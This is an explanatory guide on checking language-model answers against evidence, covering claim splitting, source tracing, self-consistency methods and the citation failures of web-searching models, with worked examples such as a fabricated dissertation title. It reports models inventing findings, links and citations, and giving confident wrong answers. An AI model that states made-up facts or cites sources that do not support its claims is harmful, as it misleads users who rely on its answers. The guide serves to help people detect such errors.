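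Someone who never checks answers may see no sign that anything is wrong. Small risks also add up. If 200 answers each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one is wrong. Occasionally checking a random answer from the "use" group shows whether the group's estimated risk is still realistic.

Checking every answer can take as much time as the model saves. Suppose someone has 100 questions that would each take 10 minutes to research without a model, or 1,000 minutes in total. Asking the model takes 1 minute per question, 10 of its answers are wrong, and checking each answer for 4 minutes catches every error. Asking the questions, checking all the answers and researching the 10 wrong ones from scratch would take 600 minutes, a saving of 400. If each check took 8 minutes, the total would be 1,000 minutes and using the model would save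 no time.

Suppose that 7 of the 10 errors are among the 30 riskiest answers. Using the 4-minute check on only those 30 brings the total down to 290 minutes but leaves 3 errors among the other 70 answers. Finding and correcting those 3 would take another 310 minutes, or about 103 minutes per error. That is worthwhile if an uncaught error would take longer than that to put right, but not if it would only cause brief embarrassment.

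## How to check an answer against evidence

Once a user has decided to check an answer, the procedure is the same for a two-minute look-up and an afternoon in an archive:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims.
2. For each claim, work out what record would exist if it were true.
3. Look it up starting from the question, not from the model's answer.
4. Look for evidence against the claim as well as for it.
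5. Give each claim a verdict: supported, contradicted or not found.
6. Correct the claim or drop it.

### Checking the dissertation answer

ChatGPT's one-sentence reply about Adam Kalai's dissertation gave the university as Carnegie Mellon, the year as 2002 and the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". Only the university is right, so a single verdict on the whole sentence would be misleading. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), people split biographies written by the ChatGPT of that time into separate claims. The average sentence contained 4.4 claims, and 40% of sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the start, so checking only the opening lines would overestimate its accuracy.

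Each claim has to make sense on its own ("Adam Kalai completed his dissertation in 2002", not "he completed it in 2002") and keep its qualifications. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), automatic splitting turns what people "said they thought" into a bare statement of what they believe. On a set of scientific claims, fact-checking software was right 54% of the time without splitting, 75% with the style of splitting used in FActScore, and 80% with a style that preserved qualifications. On a set of health claims, all three approaches scored 69% or 70%.

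The next step is to think of a record that would contain the fact. A dissertation's title page gives its title, university and date, so one document can settle all three claims. For other facts, it helps to ask who would have had to write them down. A company's founding date should be in a company register, and an experiment's result should be in the results section of a paper. If nobody would have recorded the fact, no search will settle it, and a user who needs to be certain should drop the claim.

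A search for ChatGPT's title can show only whether that title exists, while a search for "Adam Kalai PhD dissertation" can also find the real one. Searching for details from the answer can also produce misleading support. Llama, for example, wrongly placed the dissertation at MIT. Kalai mentions in his acknowledgements that he would be at MIT the following year, so someone who searched for "Adam Kalai MIT" could find that connection and take it as support for Llama's answer.

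A reader who starts from the question finds the dissertation itself, Kalai's *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* (2001). Its title page gives Carnegie Mellon and the date 16 May 2001. People normally write only one doctoral dissertation, so this title contradicts ChatGPT's. A reader who looked only for support might have missed the contradiction, because a plausible invention usually resembles the truth. Here, the dissertation's keywords include "On-line Algorithms" and "Machine Learning", and ChatGPT's title contains nearly the same phrases.

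When records disagree, the original document is better evidence than a catalogue entry about it. A page on Microsoft's website lists the dissertation as Kalai (2001), *Better Computers for Better People*, with the same report number (CMU-CS-01-132) and abstract. Someone who stopped at that page would have replaced ChatGPT's title with another that isn't on the document.

| Claim in ChatGPT's answer | What the title page gives | Verdict | Action |
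|---|---|---|---|
| The title is "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | "Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning" | Contradicted | Correct it |
| He wrote it at Carnegie Mellon | Carnegie Mellon | Supported | Keep it |
| He completed it in 2002 | 16 May 2001 | Contradicted | Correct it |

After correcting a claim, the user should reread any later claims that depend on it. Min and colleagues found biographies in which some claims depended on earlier, unsupported ones. If ChatGPT had gone on to describe the dissertation's chapters on boosting (a method of combining weak predictors), the user would have to remove that description too. The real chapters are about investment strategies, estimating a program's error rate, and search trees.

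### An invented result in a real paper

A claim about a real paper can still be false. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude in April to summarise a paper that he and Kirsten Jack published in 2018. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is a qualitative study of poems about environmental change, written in workshops with two community groups. It didn't measure memory or contain the 27% figure. The summary also gave the year as 2019. Illingworth doesn't say whether he gave Claude the text, so Claude may have answered from memory or misreported a document it had.

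The user has to open the cited paper and look for the number, not just confirm that the paper exists. Illingworth estimates that this takes about two minutes per figure, or perhaps ten with some reading around it. He asks the model to give the title, author, year and link for every number, and to quote the exact sentence that supports it so that a reader can search the document for it. He still opens the source himself, since a model can also invent the quotation.

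Illingworth reports that invented references have almost disappeared from his own use of these tools. He now sees summaries that go further than their sources, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause. This is one person's experience, but he cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 summaries by ten models, most of which generalised more broadly than the original texts. A claim therefore counts as supported only if the source supports it as worded, not just a weaker or narrower version.

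Even specialists miss errors when they check alone. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level researchers to check long AI-written reports on subjects they had published on. The team hid test claims with known answers among the real claims, and four-fifths of the test claims had planted errors. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, so they misjudged at least about a quarter of the claims with planted errors.

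The specialists did much better in later rounds, when a program checked the same claims. Wherever the program disagreed with the current verdict, the specialist compared the evidence for both sides. Accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds. The programs also became more capable with each round, so comparing the evidence does not explain all of the gain. Still, the result supports searching for contrary evidence and recording the evidence for each verdict so that someone else can challenge it.

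### What "not found" means

A verdict of "not found" can mean that a claim is almost certainly false or that the search was nearly useless. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives, can distinguish the two cases. Let p be the probability that the claim is false before the search, and m the chance that a search for a false claim finds nothing. Let c be the coverage of the source, meaning the share of true claims of this kind that a search there would find. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the claim is false becomes

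pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

Finding no record of a claim is stronger evidence that the claim is false when the source searched is more complete. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions of a certain kind and gets 400 wrong, and that searches find nothing for 95% of the false answers. (The other 5% allows for coincidences, such as a different person with the same name.) In a register that lists 95% of real items, searches would find nothing for 380 false answers and 30 true ones, so about 93% of the empty searches would concern false answers. In an archive that lists only half of real items, searches would find nothing for the same 380 false answers but for 300 true ones, so the share would fall to about 56%.

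| Where the user looked | Probability of error if the search finds nothing | If it finds a matching record |
|---|---|---|
| Register that lists 95% of real items | 93% | 3% |
| Archive that lists 50% of real items | 56% | 6% |

Before the search, the probability of error was 40%. Finding nothing in the archive therefore changes that probability little, while a match in either place is strong evidence that the claim is true.

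The starting risk matters as much as the coverage. If the model is wrong only 5% of the time on this kind of question, finding nothing in the better register raises the probability of error to 50%, which is reason to search elsewhere but not to call the answer false. Finding nothing in a second archive that also lists half of real items would raise the 56% to about 71%, if its gaps were independent of the first archive's. The gaps often overlap, since both archives may leave out small publishers, and the increase would then be smaller.

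Whether a search finds a record also depends on how the query is spelled. Kalai's title page has "On-line" with a hyphen, so an exact search for "Online Methods in Machine Learning" could miss the dissertation even if it is in the catalogue. Trying other spellings takes little time and makes an empty result stronger evidence that the catalogue has no such record.

A missing mention in Wikipedia can be evidence against a claim, but it can also mislead a checker who reads only one page. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that their checkers had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia. In seven cases the evidence was a missing mention, as with the claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Her article didn't mention the film, and the film's article didn't mention her. Another three were mistakes by the checkers, typically because the information wasn't on the subject's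 own page. For example, Zamfir Arbore's page didn't mention his work for the newspaper *Românul*, but the newspaper's page did. Checking the pages for both things a claim connects catches many such mistakes.

The full text of Illingworth's paper gives practically complete coverage, because it would include a 27% improvement in memory if the paper had reported one. Reading it all without finding that figure is therefore almost as strong as finding a contradiction, whereas not finding the figure in the abstract would be much weaker evidence against the claim.

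### Programs that split an answer and search for evidence

FActScore was also an early program for automating this kind of check. A language model splits a biography into claims that each state one fact, software fetches related passages from Wikipedia, and a language model labels each claim as supported or not. The score is the share of claims that are supported, averaged over the biographies that the tested model agreed to write. ChatGPT scored 58% when humans did the checking, and its score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

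Human checking cost about 4 dollars per biography, and the program's scores came within 2 percentage points of the human ones. The program is therefore good at estimating averages, but it could still be wrong about many single claims, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

Wikipedia is too narrow a source for most questions, so a 2024 program called SAFE searches the web. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) and Amatya, Setty and colleagues' *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describe how it works. SAFE splits the answer into claims, replaces pronouns and vague references so that each claim makes sense alone, and discards irrelevant claims. It then searches for evidence and judges each remaining claim against the results.

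Later programs tried to make this more selective or efficient, according to the summaries in *ElementCheck* (2026). VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could settle. VeriFastScore uses a small model trained to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass. FaStFact reads longer pieces of documents instead of search-engine snippets, and it skips the search for claims that its model already judges with high confidence. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* set the confidence threshold for skipping at 99.5%. Skipping reduces the number of searches, but it leaves the checking model's confident mistakes uncorrected.

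DeepFact-Eval, by Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, checks each claim more thoroughly. It reads the whole report for context, plans several different searches, summarises the documents it finds, and generates follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again. It was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on the team's own test of research reports. This result may overstate its advantage, because programs of this kind also helped to revise the test's answer key.

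Like the six-step procedure, DeepFact-Eval has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for claims that the evidence doesn't settle. It judges whole sentences and counts a sentence as supported only if every part is supported. This avoids mistakes in splitting sentences into parts, but the verdict doesn't show which part is wrong.

An answer can get a high score from such a program without being useful. Amatya and colleagues point out that FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore give credit for supported claims even when they are irrelevant to the request. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for all the models that wrote long answers. ChatGPT's reply about the dissertation would earn one point out of three for naming the right university, though the user asked only for the title. Changing the evidence source or the judging model also affected the scores more than any of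 the five training methods the team compared.

### Having the model question its own answer

Searching the web for every claim is slow, so researchers also tried having a model check itself from memory. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the claims in the draft.
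3. It answers each question separately, without seeing the draft.
4. It rewrites the draft to remove conflicts with those answers.

In one example, a model's draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When asked separately where each was born, the model answers Chicago and Boston, so it drops both names.

The method helped Llama 65B, a Meta model. Only about 17% of the names in its lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. The FActScore of its biographies rose from 55.9 to 71.4, while the average number of claims per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. By those averages, unsupported claims roughly halved, from about 7 to between 3 and 4 per biography, and the number of supported claims hardly changed.

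Two results from the experiment support starting a search from the question. Hiding the draft while the model answered raised the FActScore from 60.8 to 63.7, because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to repeat it. Open questions ("Where was she born?") led to 22% of the final list entries being correct, compared with 19% for yes-or-no questions ("Was she born in New York?"). These differences are small and come from one old model. For very rare facts, a system that searched the web still did better than Chain-of-Verification.

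### Asking the same question several times

A simpler shortcut is to ask the question again and see whether the answer changes. SelfCheckGPT (2023) is based on this idea, and *Do I Really Know?* (2026) uses a version of it. The model first gives its most likely answer, then generates several more with some randomness. Another prompt compares each of these with the first answer, with an instruction to ignore correctness. If at least half agree with the first answer, the model keeps it, and otherwise it abstains.

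Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts a number on the disagreement. Software groups the answers by meaning, so that "3 July" and "July 3rd" count as the same. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, give the formula as

SE = −Σ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ),

where P(Cᵢ) is the probability that an answer belongs to group i. When a DeepSeek model gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, each group had a share of one third, and the entropy was log 3, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. If it had given 3 July every time, the entropy would have been 0, and it would also have been 0 if it had given the true date every time. Semantic entropy measures only how much the answers vary.

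Li and colleagues decide how much disagreement is too much by comparing a question's score with the scores of questions the model reliably gets right. Suppose there are 99 such questions, and only 2 have a disagreement score at least as high as the new question's. The p-value is then (1 + 2) / (1 + 99), or 3%, so a score this high would be unusual for a question the model can answer. The method combines several scores in this way and limits how often it raises a false alarm. All the scores depend on disagreement between answers or on the model's own probabilities, so combining them adds no outside evidence.

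### Errors that stay the same

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further answers, generated with some randomness, all meant the same thing as the original. Larger models made far fewer unstable errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Semantic entropy detected unstable errors well, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across four models and two sets of questions. For self-consistent errors, its AUROCs ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. This partly follows from the definition, because self-consistent errors show no disagreement, while some correct answers vary a little and so get higher entropy scores.

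Post-training appears to make confident errors more common. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five base models and the assistants built from them on 22,267 factual questions. It counted an answer as confident if the model gave its words an average probability of at least 95%. Each base model made 38 to 104 confident errors, while each assistant made 560 to 2,061. For two of the assistants, about a quarter of confident answers were wrong. Among the questions with page-view data, confident errors were most common for subjects with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia views a month.

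The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For Qwen3-8B, confident errors rise 35-fold in one table and 10-fold in another. Both increases are large, but all the models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the much larger models behind Claude or ChatGPT.

When Huang, Li and colleagues asked each question again ten times, the same false name recurred for 68.4% of the confident errors. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for the assistants. The team also tried several remedies that need no retraining, adjusting them to keep at least 97% of the correct answers. Voting among ten answers removed 6.8% of the confident errors, and no remedy removed more than 8.3%.

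Asking the model to review its answer sometimes made the results worse. The prompt asked whether the previous answer was factually correct and allowed the model to reply that it didn't know. One model kept 81% of its correct answers after this review, while another kept only 1.9% and withdrew nearly all the others. So if a model abandons an answer when a user asks "are you sure?", that answer may have been correct.

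These results are consistent with those for Chain-of-Verification. A model writing a long list can include a name that it would reject if asked about that person alone, and a separate question exposes the mistake. If the model repeats the mistake when asked separately, the check misses it. Asking again is an easy way to catch unstable guesses, but matching answers are weak evidence that the answer is true.

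Errors may be stable partly because models learn some of their own false statements during training. In a common form of post-training, the model reasons at length and software rewards it if the final answer is right, even if the reasoning contains false statements. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tracked such statements in six open models. The models later became more likely to pick out the rewarded false statements, by an average of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. The increase was nearly as large for statements the model had retracted before answering. Models also became less likely to abstain on questions about the rewarded false statements. The effect per statement is small, but between a quarter and a half of the sentences in the models' reasoning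 contained a false claim.

### When a second model or a multiple-choice question helps

Asking a second model is more useful than asking the same model again because different models tend to invent different things. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They also trained detectors that used a second model's activations, and these worked best when the second model was larger and from a different family. An ordinary user can do the equivalent by asking a strong model from another company in a new conversation, without mentioning the first answer.

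Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how much a second model's agreement lowers the probability of error. Suppose the first answer has a 40% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the second model gives the same wrong answer 10% of the time, and if it is right, the second model agrees 60% of the time. Of these figures, only the 10% is close to a measured one. Agreement then lowers the probability of error from 40% to 10%, and disagreement raises it to 60%. Agreement lowers it less when both models could have learned the same popular misconception.

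Disagreement between models doesn't show which one is right, if any. Three chatbots gave conflicting titles for Kalai's dissertation, which was a good reason to look for the title page, but choosing the most convincing title would not have helped.

Multiple-choice questions can help when a model has stored a fact but can't recall it, as happened in the WikiProfile test. Huang, Li and colleagues found that for confident errors on ordinary trivia, the start of the correct answer typically ranked fifth or sixth among the model's predictions. For rare facts, it typically ranked 16th in one model and 42nd in another. Seeing the right option is therefore more likely to help with a half-familiar fact than with a very obscure one, although the researchers didn't test this directly.

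Offering options can also lead a model to choose a falsehood. Atmakuru and Goyal measured what models had memorised by offering the invented statement alongside three other wrong options. They warn that a model that picks it might never have produced it unprompted. A user's own options may leave out the right answer, so it is better to take them from a catalogue search that returned several possible works, and to add "none of these". The user can then use the model's choice to decide which record to open first.

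## Checking answers from models that search the web

A model that searches the web can take a fact from a page instead of recalling it, which prevents many errors. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) asked four models 783 questions about past facts, with search off and then on. With search on, accuracy rose from 76% to 91% for GPT-5 and from 41% to 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

Search also introduces some errors. On the 681 questions where Haiku used search, it corrected 295 answers it had got wrong from memory but replaced 33 right answers with wrong ones. Another 143 answers were wrong both from memory and with search.

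The errors that remain have different causes. A model may not search when it should, or may search and find nothing useful. It may find a page about someone else with the same name, use an unreliable page, or link to a page that doesn't support its claim. Most of these failures are easier to spot than an error from memory, because the reader can open the links.

### Not searching, or finding nothing useful

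Kale also asked 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, such as who now runs a company. The models searched the web on 88% to 94% of these questions, and every answer they gave without searching was wrong. An answer about a recent or rare fact is therefore best treated as coming from memory if it has no links. The user can then ask the model to search.

Even with search available, the models got only 61% to 71% of these questions right. Most failed searches came from a badly worded query or a poor choice of sources. The model had found good evidence and then misused it in only 7% to 17% of the failures Kale examined. The answers weren't hard to find. When Kale's own program searched Google and gave the models a summary of the top two results, they got 85% to 91% right.

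If an answer gives a precise detail but the linked pages cover only the general subject, the search may have failed. Repeated searches are another sign of failure, in applications that show them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 76% of the changed facts after one search but only 27% after two, probably because it searched again when the first search had failed.

The model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. On the questions about past facts, the average gap between Sonnet's confidence and its accuracy grew from 8 to 21 percentage points when search was on.

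### The wrong person or a poor page

In December 2025 a First Nation near Halifax, Nova Scotia, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because its leaders had read a false claim online that he was a convicted sex offender. Google's AI-generated search summary had mixed his biography with that of another man with the same surname, according to a *Globe and Mail* report in the AI Incident Database.

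A reader can catch this kind of error by checking the linked page for a second identifying detail, such as the person's occupation or home town. Shared names are more common among obscure subjects. In their river data, Braslavski and colleagues found 3,293 names that were not unique after removing the labels Wikipedia adds to tell namesakes apart.

Sometimes a model answers wrongly because it relies on a poor web page. *SearchAuditor* (2026) describes a test in which the model Kimi K2.6 had to work out a person's surname from clues about their education, marriage and treatment on social media. One of its search results was a crossword-solving site with a clue about the surname of someone from South Sudan. The model settled on a South Sudanese public figure, but the right answer was Chikwe. It makes sense to look for a better source when a page exists to attract search traffic, or has no author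 and no sources.

A reliable website can also have an outdated page. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 8 August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, but Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, answered yes, and linked to an old article on PayPal's own site.

Luna often answered from snippets, the short extracts on a search results page. In tests on 225 recently changed facts, it opened no page in 54% of the cases where it searched. The researchers then gave seven model set-ups the same search results. Answers from snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

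That difference doesn't prove that reading the page prevents the error, since the questions may have differed in difficulty. A more direct test used 50 outdated claims about sport. Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of them when it had to find the right page among the search results, and none when the researchers put the same page in the prompt. A user who already has a reliable page can paste it into the conversation. Otherwise, the date on the linked page is the first thing to check for any fact that can change.

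### Dead and invented links

Models can invent web addresses as well as references. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often this happens in systems that can search, in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. These systems include deep research agents, which are programs that run many searches and then write a long report with links.

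The researchers collected the links from ten systems' answers to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. Software tried to open each link and, if that failed, looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classified a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy, because the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it did not. The table gives results for five of the systems.

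| System | Links | Dead | Dead with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The last column is only an estimate of invented links, because some real pages that have since disappeared were never archived and will look invented. But none of the dead links from GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models had an archived copy, which suggests that these models wrote some addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results.

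Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than ordinary models with search, at 10.7% compared with 4.8%. The 10.7% figure combines two agents. Google's supplied nearly three-quarters of the links and had by far the highest rate, while OpenAI's had a lower rate than most of the ordinary models. The result is therefore better evidence about Google's 2025 agent than about research agents in general.

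The share of dead links also varied by subject. In a second test with 168,021 links from three models, it ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reached 17.4% in medicine.

These errors are easy to fix. The researchers wrote a short program, urlhealth, that tests a link and looks it up in the archive, and let three models use it to correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it or took too long to respond. In a sample of these, 89% were working or blocked rather than dead. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

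### Links that don't support the claim

A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to research questions and write reports with links. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, with GPT-5 Mini lowest and Claude Opus 4.5 highest.

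Those figures probably make the reports look worse than they were. A language model judged separately whether each page supported the claim, so a sentence that needed two pages could fail on both. The software also assigned a link at the end of a passage to every sentence before it that had no link. Even so, a user can't assume that a relevant page contains the claim.

Letting models search more made their citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the linked page supported fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. A long report with a hundred links may therefore need more checking per claim than a short answer with two.

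Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced how claims stop matching the pages they link to in three open-source research agents. In these agents, several models pass notes to each other before one of them writes the report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, errors affected only 4% of the extracts from single documents, but 62% of the sentences in summaries that combined all the documents from a search. The model that wrote the final report introduced 85% of the errors that readers would see. About 31% of its errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out one of the pages a sentence relied on.

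A claim can therefore be true even when its link doesn't support it, and this happens with short answers too. The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, on more than 4,000 factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the linked pages didn't fully support 56% of the correct answers in February 2026, up from 37% in October 2025. Google objected that the study had "serious holes".

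A linked page that contradicts the answer is a much stronger warning than one that lacks the claim. Walters and colleagues looked at the links attached to answers about facts that had changed. Of the 33 links attached to outdated answers, 27 led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with only 6 of the 694 links attached to current answers. In that test, a reader who opened the link would have caught most of the outdated answers.

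In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search legal databases before answering. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if it cited a real source that didn't support it. The tools have changed since then, so these rates are out of date, but a real case cited for the wrong legal point is still harder to notice than an invented one.

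### Does rarity still predict errors?

Search should help most with rare facts, because models recall those worst. The test of AI Overviews is consistent with this. About 91% of the February answers were right, on questions from SimpleQA, which covers details such as obscure dates and names. Gemini 2.5 Pro, answering without search, had scored 56.5% on questions from the revised version of SimpleQA. The models and questions differed, so search may not explain the whole gap.

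Rarity can still predict errors when a system retrieves pages. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) reports results for two systems that look up Wikipedia content to answer questions about pictures. The table groups the questions by their subject's monthly page views.

| Monthly page views | SKIP | RA-CM3 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | 74% | 71% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 66% | 63% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 54% | 53% |
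| Under 100 | 41% | 40% |

In a sample of 1,200 errors, the collection had no entry for the subject in 26% of cases, and the system missed an existing entry in 12%. The open web covers far more subjects than Wikipedia, so a model with live search should find no information on a subject less often. Some of the gap may also come from the difficulty of recognising obscure subjects in pictures.

Search software can miss a page about a rare subject. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites evidence that software that matches texts by meaning does well mainly on names that were common in its training data. An older method that matches the words themselves did much better on simple questions about named things. A user who suspects that a model has missed a page can search for the exact name themselves, in quotation marks.

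Checking claims against more pages doesn't always help. Braslavski and colleagues gave extra Wikipedia pages to the program that checked the models' claims, but not to the models that wrote the answers. For Llama's claims about rare rivers, the share labelled as supported rose from 25% to 29%, because the extra pages contained facts missing from the river's own short article. For GPT-5's claims about the most popular rivers, the share fell from 74% to 66%, and for its Chinese answers about rivers in general, it fell from 38% to 20%.

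Adding a page can't remove another page's support, so the drops were probably mistakes by the checking program. It considered only the five paragraphs that seemed most relevant, and the extra pages could push the supporting paragraph out of those five. A model that searches has to make a similar selection before it answers, although this experiment didn't test that.

Rare subjects also make checking harder. They have fewer pages, and several of those pages may have copied the same source.

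### A short check for a cited answer

This check applies to each claim that matters, and the reader can stop as soon as the claim fails.

1. **Open the link.** If it is dead, look for a copy in the Wayback Machine.
2. **Find the passage.** Search the page for the name or number. If it isn't there, the claim has no support yet, but it may still be true.
3. **Compare the exact claim.** The person, date, unit and scope all have to match. In September 2025, Wikipedia gave the Chicago River's length as 156 miles and Wikidata gave 1.6. Braslavski and colleagues call the smaller figure an error, but it is close to the length of the main stem alone, while the larger one covers the whole system of branches and canals.
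4. **Trace it to the first source.** Follow the page's own references back to whoever recorded the fact, such as a registry, a court or the researchers who made the measurement.
5. **Confirm that two sources are independent.** If the first source is out of reach, find a second page that got the fact some other way.

Pages that share a source often share its wording, its rounding or an unusual mistake. If one page is older and the others refer to it, or if none of them gives any source, the reader should count them as one source. Suppose each of three pages has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if two of them copied the third.

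Microsoft's website lists Adam Kalai's dissertation under the wrong title, "Better Computers for Better People", which shows why the later steps matter. Suppose a model with search gives that title and links to the page. The link works, the author and year are right, and the title on the page matches the answer word for word. A program that tested only whether the page supports the claim would accept the wrong answer.

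The page is only a catalogue entry, but the reader can use its report number to find the dissertation, whose title page shows that the answer is wrong. If the reader had looked for a second page instead, a bibliography that copied Microsoft's entry would have seemed to confirm the mistake.
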